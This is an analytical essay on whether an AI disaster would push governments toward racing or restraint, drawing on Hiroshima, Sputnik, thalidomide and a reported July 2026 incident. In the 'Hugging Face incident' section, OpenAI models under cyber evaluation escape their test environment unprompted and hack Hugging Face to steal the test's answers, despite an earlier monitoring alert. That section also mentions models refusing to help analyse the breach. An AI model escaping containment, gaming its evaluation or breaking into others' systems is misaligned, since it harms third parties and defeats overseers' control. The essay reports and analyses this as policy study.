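In debates about artificial intelligence, people often take their examples from 1945. Some cite Hiroshima to argue that governments should restrain a dangerous technology, while others cite the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb, to argue that a country should develop such a technology before its rivals do. The second group favors racing, which means developing more capable AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival. If an AI disaster happened, both groups would already have a way to explain it.

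### Hiroshima as a warning, the Manhattan Project as a model

Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, invoked Hiroshima in a July 2026 essay for the think tank Chatham House. *Britain’s place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026) lists technological change among the dangers facing the country. Her main point about AI, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, was that governments must not wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before they agree on rules. She wrote that agreement on nuclear weapons came only after the world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and "asked what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands," a passage quoted in GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*. The phrase "wrong hands" implies that the bomb had been in the right hands until then,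 which fits the American account of 1945 but not the Japanese one.

Cooper was right that agreement came after Hiroshima, but it took a long time. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Stalin had sped up his bomb program within weeks of the bombing, and his scientists tested a bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons. Hiroshima therefore led to an arms race long before it led to a treaty, which strengthens Cooper's case for acting early but also gives reason to doubt that an AI disaster would make governments cooperate.

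Others treat the making of the bomb as a model. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any mental work as well as people. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and government laboratories to speed up scientific research. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

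But people also cite the Manhattan Project as a warning to slow down, or to call for self-regulation. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the AI race to it in July 2026 because he feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks. His colleague Leo Gao compared rapid AI progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes both. Two months later, Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said that the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

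Zhao's version fits the history best. The Americans began the project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, their investigators in Europe had found that Germany was not close to having one, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving.

The nuclear comparison also has more general weaknesses. An atomic bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so the country that built it first could decide what to do with it. A company that builds the most capable AI first might not control it, and then winning the race would be worth much less. Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has made the files public. AI also has thousands of ordinary uses, so a general ban would deprive people of far more than a ban on bombs would. The bombing of Hiroshima was a deliberate act by a government at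 war, but an "AI Hiroshima" might be an accident or a crime, and people could disagree much more about whom to blame.

### One attack, told twice

Suppose that four men attack an American city with a homemade weapon and kill 4,000 people. Investigators establish these facts:

- The attackers were Americans without scientific training. They had help from two AI models, one from an American company, whose safeguards they evaded, and a Chinese one that they had downloaded.
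- Three weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool at the American company flagged one of their accounts. An employee looked at the alert and did nothing.
- Doctors used a third model, also American, to work out how to treat the injured, and they believe this saved about 1,000 people.
- The American company's next model, which it has not released, refuses the attackers' requests when investigators try them.
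- One attacker had received money from abroad, and nobody can find out who sent it.

A senator who wants restraint might say: "For years these companies have rushed out stronger models. One of them was warned about the killers and ignored it. Four men used AI to build a weapon they could never have built without it, and 4,000 people are dead. Nobody should train a stronger model until its makers can show it is safe."

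A senator who wants to race might say: "Four murderers, one of them with foreign money, killed 4,000 people with help from a Chinese model that anyone can download. American AI saved a thousand of the injured. Our newest model would have refused to help the killers. We need to build more like it before our enemies build something worse."

| | Told for restraint | Told for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose deaths count? | The 4,000, and everyone a stronger model might kill | The 4,000, and everyone whom better AI could save |
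| When does the story start? | Years earlier, with the rush to release models | With the release of the Chinese model |
| Who acted? | A company that ignored an alert | Four murderers and whoever paid them |
| What would otherwise have happened? | Without AI, the attackers would have failed | With better AI, the attackers would have failed |
| What follows from it? | Stop until developers can show that stronger models are safe | Build stronger models faster |

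Both senators have their facts right, but each adds a counterfactual that the investigators have not established. The attackers might have carried out the attack without AI. They might also have tricked the newer model, even though it refused in a test.

Both counterfactuals could be true. The attackers might have failed without AI and also with better AI, and succeeded only because the models available at the time were capable enough to help them and too easy to fool. In that case, the senator who wants to race has a good point, because the Chinese model is already on thousands of computers and a halt in training would not remove it. The senator who wants restraint can reply that the next model might refuse this request and still create a danger that nobody has tested for. Choosing between them requires knowing how risky the next model is, and the attack provides little evidence about that.

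### From a disaster to a race

An official who wants to use the attack as a reason to race has several arguments available, and each has some truth in it.

The simplest framing is to blame the person who misused the AI, or a foreign rival. If the danger comes from bad people, the remedy is for good people to have the best technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in the summer of 2026, during a dispute over models that anyone can download. According to the programmer Simon Willison, he warned of authoritarian governments building AI "more powerful than those built by the US," and of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks. Amodei does not think this settles the matter, since he also signed a statement the same month asking for the means to slow AI down. But after an attack with a foreign connection, the public would probably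 hear much more about the rival than about the dangers of racing.

Another argument is that only better AI can defend people against AI. This is partly right, because defenders need tools as fast as the attackers'. But giving hospitals and security teams existing models is a different policy from training more capable ones as quickly as possible, which may also arm the next attacker. Someone who makes this argument can easily move from supporting the first policy to supporting the second.

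A third argument is that the system failed because it was too weak, and that a more intelligent model would have recognized that it was being tricked and refused. That could be true of some misuse. But when a model behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, greater ability makes the behavior harder to stop.

The last argument counts the lives that faster progress would save. It has the same structure as the saved-lives argument about the atomic bombs:

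Lives saved by racing = (months gained × deaths per month that advanced AI would prevent) − (added chance of a catastrophe × deaths in it)

About 60 million people die in the world each year. If advanced AI allowed doctors to prevent one death in a hundred, it would save 600,000 people a year. A six-month pause after the attack would then mean 300,000 preventable deaths, 75 times as many as the attack caused. A politician could use that figure to make a pause look monstrous.

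The figure leaves out the deaths that racing could cause. Suppose that skipping the pause raised the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. If the chance rose by 0.3 percentage points, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved, and above that, racing would be expected to kill more people than it saved. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, an added chance of about 1 in 27,000 is enough. Nobody can measure chances that small, and the one death in a hundred is also a guess, so the answer depends on the assumptions, as it does with Hiroshima.

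### Why a warning might not work

Some people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, a survivable incident that changes how people judge the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI far more intelligent than humans would kill everyone, advise against relying on one. They explain why in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

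Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a system much less capable than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt and leave people time to react. People can then say that the disaster has nothing to do with superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies might answer that the real risk was AI in the wrong hands, and ask to "rush ahead to build a better pandemic-defense AI." Or they might say that the terrorist could trick the model only because it was "too dumb," so the solution is to make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may be too cynical.

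The main historical example in *Will there be warning shots?* is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, experts had warned that a virus might escape from a laboratory, and afterwards nobody could rule out that one had. The paper argues that this doubt alone should have been enough for governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research still continued in most of the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The paper suggests that a ban may now be harder to get because the subject has become partisan.

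They also doubt that AI companies would learn the right technical lesson from a disaster. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials, and the agency later landed six crews on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies do not understand their models well enough to trace failures this way, and instead retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare.

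Other advocates of a halt have tried to work out what a successful warning shot would require. It has to come early enough for governments to respond. It has to be sudden, because people get used to gradual harm, and surprising, because an event they already expected gives them no reason to change their minds. People also have to feel its effects. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but Americans remember the lines at gas stations.

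Whether a disaster discourages racing depends most on whether people blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. A pandemic might lead to neither. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that an AI model had helped someone make a virus would be even harder. Doctors would also be using AI to look for a vaccine, which would give people a reason to want more AI. Military shocks are even less likely to discourage racing, since a general who sees a rival's AI win a battle will want similar AI. Cyberattacks usually lead to calls for better defensive AI.

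To change policy, a disaster also needs a worked-out response and people in a position to push it through. The hypothetical attack is sudden and horrifying, and investigators have established that the killers used AI. Whether it produces hostility to AI or to China would depend largely on which of the two senators had a bill ready.

### Earlier shocks

Sputnik is the clearest example of a shock that led to a race. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, and nobody was hurt, but Americans took it as proof that a rival had overtaken them. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and a new military research agency and begun spending heavily on science education. Politicians also warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, which turned out not to exist.

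The terrorists who attacked the United States on September 11, 2001, were based mainly in Afghanistan, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded by also overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

The thalidomide disaster led to restraint. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed this sedative to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The United States escaped most of the harm because an American official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. Congress still passed a strict new drug law in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun working on drug legislation before the scandal, mainly because he was concerned about prices. His law required companies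 to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety. Like the officials who wanted to invade Iraq, Kefauver used a shock to advance a plan he already had, but his law did address the general problem of badly tested drugs.

Countries responded differently to the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and their government closed its plants. France kept its reactors, and the Soviet Union went on running others of the Chernobyl type. Soviet officials at first put most of the blame on the operators, but an international panel later gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The difference mattered for policy because a government that blames the operators can train new ones and keep the reactors.

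| Shock | Main explanation at the time | Who was ready with a plan? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | A rival had pulled ahead | Supporters of missiles and space research | A race |
| September 11, 2001 | Foreign enemies | Officials who wanted to overthrow Iraq's government | Two wars, one against the wrong target |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Companies sold a badly tested drug | Kefauver, with a drug bill | Strict limits |
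| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet operators and Soviet reactors | Anti-nuclear movements in Western Europe | Limits in some countries |

In all four cases, people had a plan ready, so readiness cannot explain why only some led to restraint. How people explained the event seems to matter more. Americans saw Sputnik and September 11 as the work of an enemy, while they blamed thalidomide on a product and its makers. No country fell behind a rival by refusing to sell the drug, and nobody proposed developing a stronger sedative in response. Italy could likewise give up nuclear power without fearing that France would conquer it.

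AI resembles thalidomide in that private companies make and sell it. It resembles Sputnik in that two great powers both want it, and many people think the best protection against AI is more AI. But rivals can still agree to limits. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders so badly that they set up a direct line between them and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests the following year. Both sides had feared a war that neither would survive. An AI disaster would be more likely to produce an agreement if American and Chinese leaders both saw it as something that could have happened to them.

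### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident, in which nobody died, tested this on a small scale in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was running on OpenAI's models. The company had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Without being told to, they left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

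OpenAI (2026) published its account under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation," which does not mention that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In the text, OpenAI was more direct, calling the event "unprecedented" and listing what the models did. It described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and explained that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Its "primary lesson" was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. It also wrote that advanced models need to help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI thus presented the models as the actors, began the story with a routine test, and included more use of powerful AI in the remedy. But it also accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" and shut away the most capable model involved, a research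 prototype.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI safety would not come from "any single company working in secret" but from openness and "broad access to AI for every defender." His reason was practical, since leading American models had refused to help his staff analyze the breach because their requests looked like preparations for an attack. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the fullest collection of early reactions, interprets his position as a call for fewer guardrails. Delangue told CBS News that the incident was "very weird and unprecedented" (*CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). He still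 thought existing laws against hacking were probably enough to deal with AI, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026).

China had no part in the attack, but it entered the discussion within a day. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones, so that companies would not have to depend on Chinese models in an emergency. His point about defense is reasonable, and he did not ask anyone to speed up the most advanced research, but it shows how quickly an accident at an American company can become an argument about competition with China. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, which he said would oblige them to defend the people they had disarmed.

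Safety researchers saw the incident as the warning they had been waiting for. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, stressed that no human had been involved, nobody had intended the attack, and it had done real harm. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot." The security researcher Jake Williams blamed OpenAI rather than its models. He suspected an ordinary failure of control and called the claim that the test environment had been highly isolated "either a cop out or a marketing strategy."

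Later evidence supported Williams's emphasis on the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of August 26 revealed that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Starting the story with the escape instead of June 27 makes it about surprisingly capable machines rather than people who had a warning and let the test continue.

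The predictions in *Will there be warning shots?* were only partly right. As Yudkowsky and Soares expected, a company answered an AI incident by recommending more AI for defense. But nobody could sensibly say that the models had failed because they were too weak, and some of the strongest calls for a slowdown came from inside the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." He said that OpenAI had paused training and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. On July 28, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

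They did not offer to slow down alone, citing "intense competitive pressure." Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. A company that believes this can sincerely want a slowdown and still keep racing until one happens.

### What governments did

American policy had begun to change before the incident. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for many years. In early June Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test new models for 30 days before release. The order ruled out a mandatory license. Later that week the government put export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off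 both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards.

After the Hugging Face incident, members of Congress quickly proposed laws. On July 23 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The White House had been briefed on the incident and was monitoring it, according to a news report published by Lieu's office. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with a broader bill on AI oversight, warned in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that the attack could be the first in a series of worsening accidents. Greg Casar of Texas signed a letter, published by his office, that asked OpenAI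 to release its logs and treated the incident as a national security matter. In Tech Policy Press, the consumer group Public Citizen called for hearings and mandatory incident reporting.

The Kill Switch Act, the best-known bill, would not have covered the event that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's models broke out of a structured test, and one of them had never been offered to anyone. Kefauver's drug law also failed to address the exact fault behind the thalidomide scandal, but it would at least have covered the drug.

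In early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws said that recent reports of AI agents cheating and hacking "should serve as a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Anthropic had already paused some of its AI training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy had his own kill switch bill, but senators expected none of the proposals to advance (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

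Republican leaders responded by arguing for racing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that the companies could slow themselves down if they wished, but "we cannot have a moratorium" because "we will lose our edge to China." Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that he also said the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) describes his policy as unfettered development to outpace China.

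On September 29 Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews. He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, adding that "we're leading by a lot," according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). His claim of a large lead weakens the case for racing, because a country that is far ahead can slow down for a while without losing its lead. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies "have to self-police." Trahan had already rejected that approach in a post quoted by FedScoop, saying that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system."

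By the end of November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. Britain, meanwhile, was preparing to lead the G20 group of large economies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use the position to seek global rules against loss of control over AI, but that it needs the United States and China to take part.

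The incident led to voluntary promises, some pauses by companies and many bills, but no new federal law. It met some of the conditions for a successful warning shot, since it was sudden and OpenAI confirmed that AI had caused it. It did not meet others, because few people outside the industry felt any effect, and those who did disagreed about whether the problem was AI, OpenAI or a shortage of good defensive tools.

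### Could a disaster bring strict limits?

A disaster that killed thousands might well produce the limits that the Hugging Face incident, a break-in at a technology company, did not. In June, despite its promise never to stifle AI, the government used its legal powers to force a company to switch off its best models over a flaw in their safeguards, before anyone had reported a death. Congress also has several bills waiting, with sponsors in both parties.

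Yudkowsky and Soares, though pessimistic, accept that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a disaster caused by a much simpler AI to get their ban. They cite the invasion of Iraq as a precedent. People in many governments would have to be ready beforehand. The precedent is uncomfortable because Yudkowsky and Soares are recommending the kind of opportunism they expect from the AI companies. They would reply that superintelligence really is dangerous, so a ban would be right even if the disaster was a poor argument for it.

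Some people who want limits on AI think a disaster isn't necessary to get them. Officials took the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had exploded one, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten presidents as well as everyone else. Lost jobs might also turn voters against AI. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are some evidence for this view, because the signers acted after an incident without casualties.

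The survey experiments on nuclear weapons suggest that an AI disaster could either lower or raise public support for racing. Pictures of the disaster might turn people against racing, as vivid descriptions of a nuclear attack turned some Americans against a strike. But a president might regain their support by presenting racing as the way to protect American lives, just as the prospect of saving soldiers raised support for using the bomb. The first proposal people hear after a disaster could also affect which later ones seem moderate, as the first option did in the Iran experiment. These experiments asked about imaginary wars, though, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond to an AI disaster.

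Strict limits would not necessarily slow the race either. If the public blamed the four attackers, Congress might restrict downloadable models, require companies to monitor their users and give the police more powers. These measures could be sensible, but they would leave the largest companies free to train more capable models as fast as before. They might even help those companies by removing free competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking rules for a similar reason. Limits would slow the race only if they applied to developing the most capable models, and a government that blamed China for the attack would have little reason to impose such limits on its own companies.
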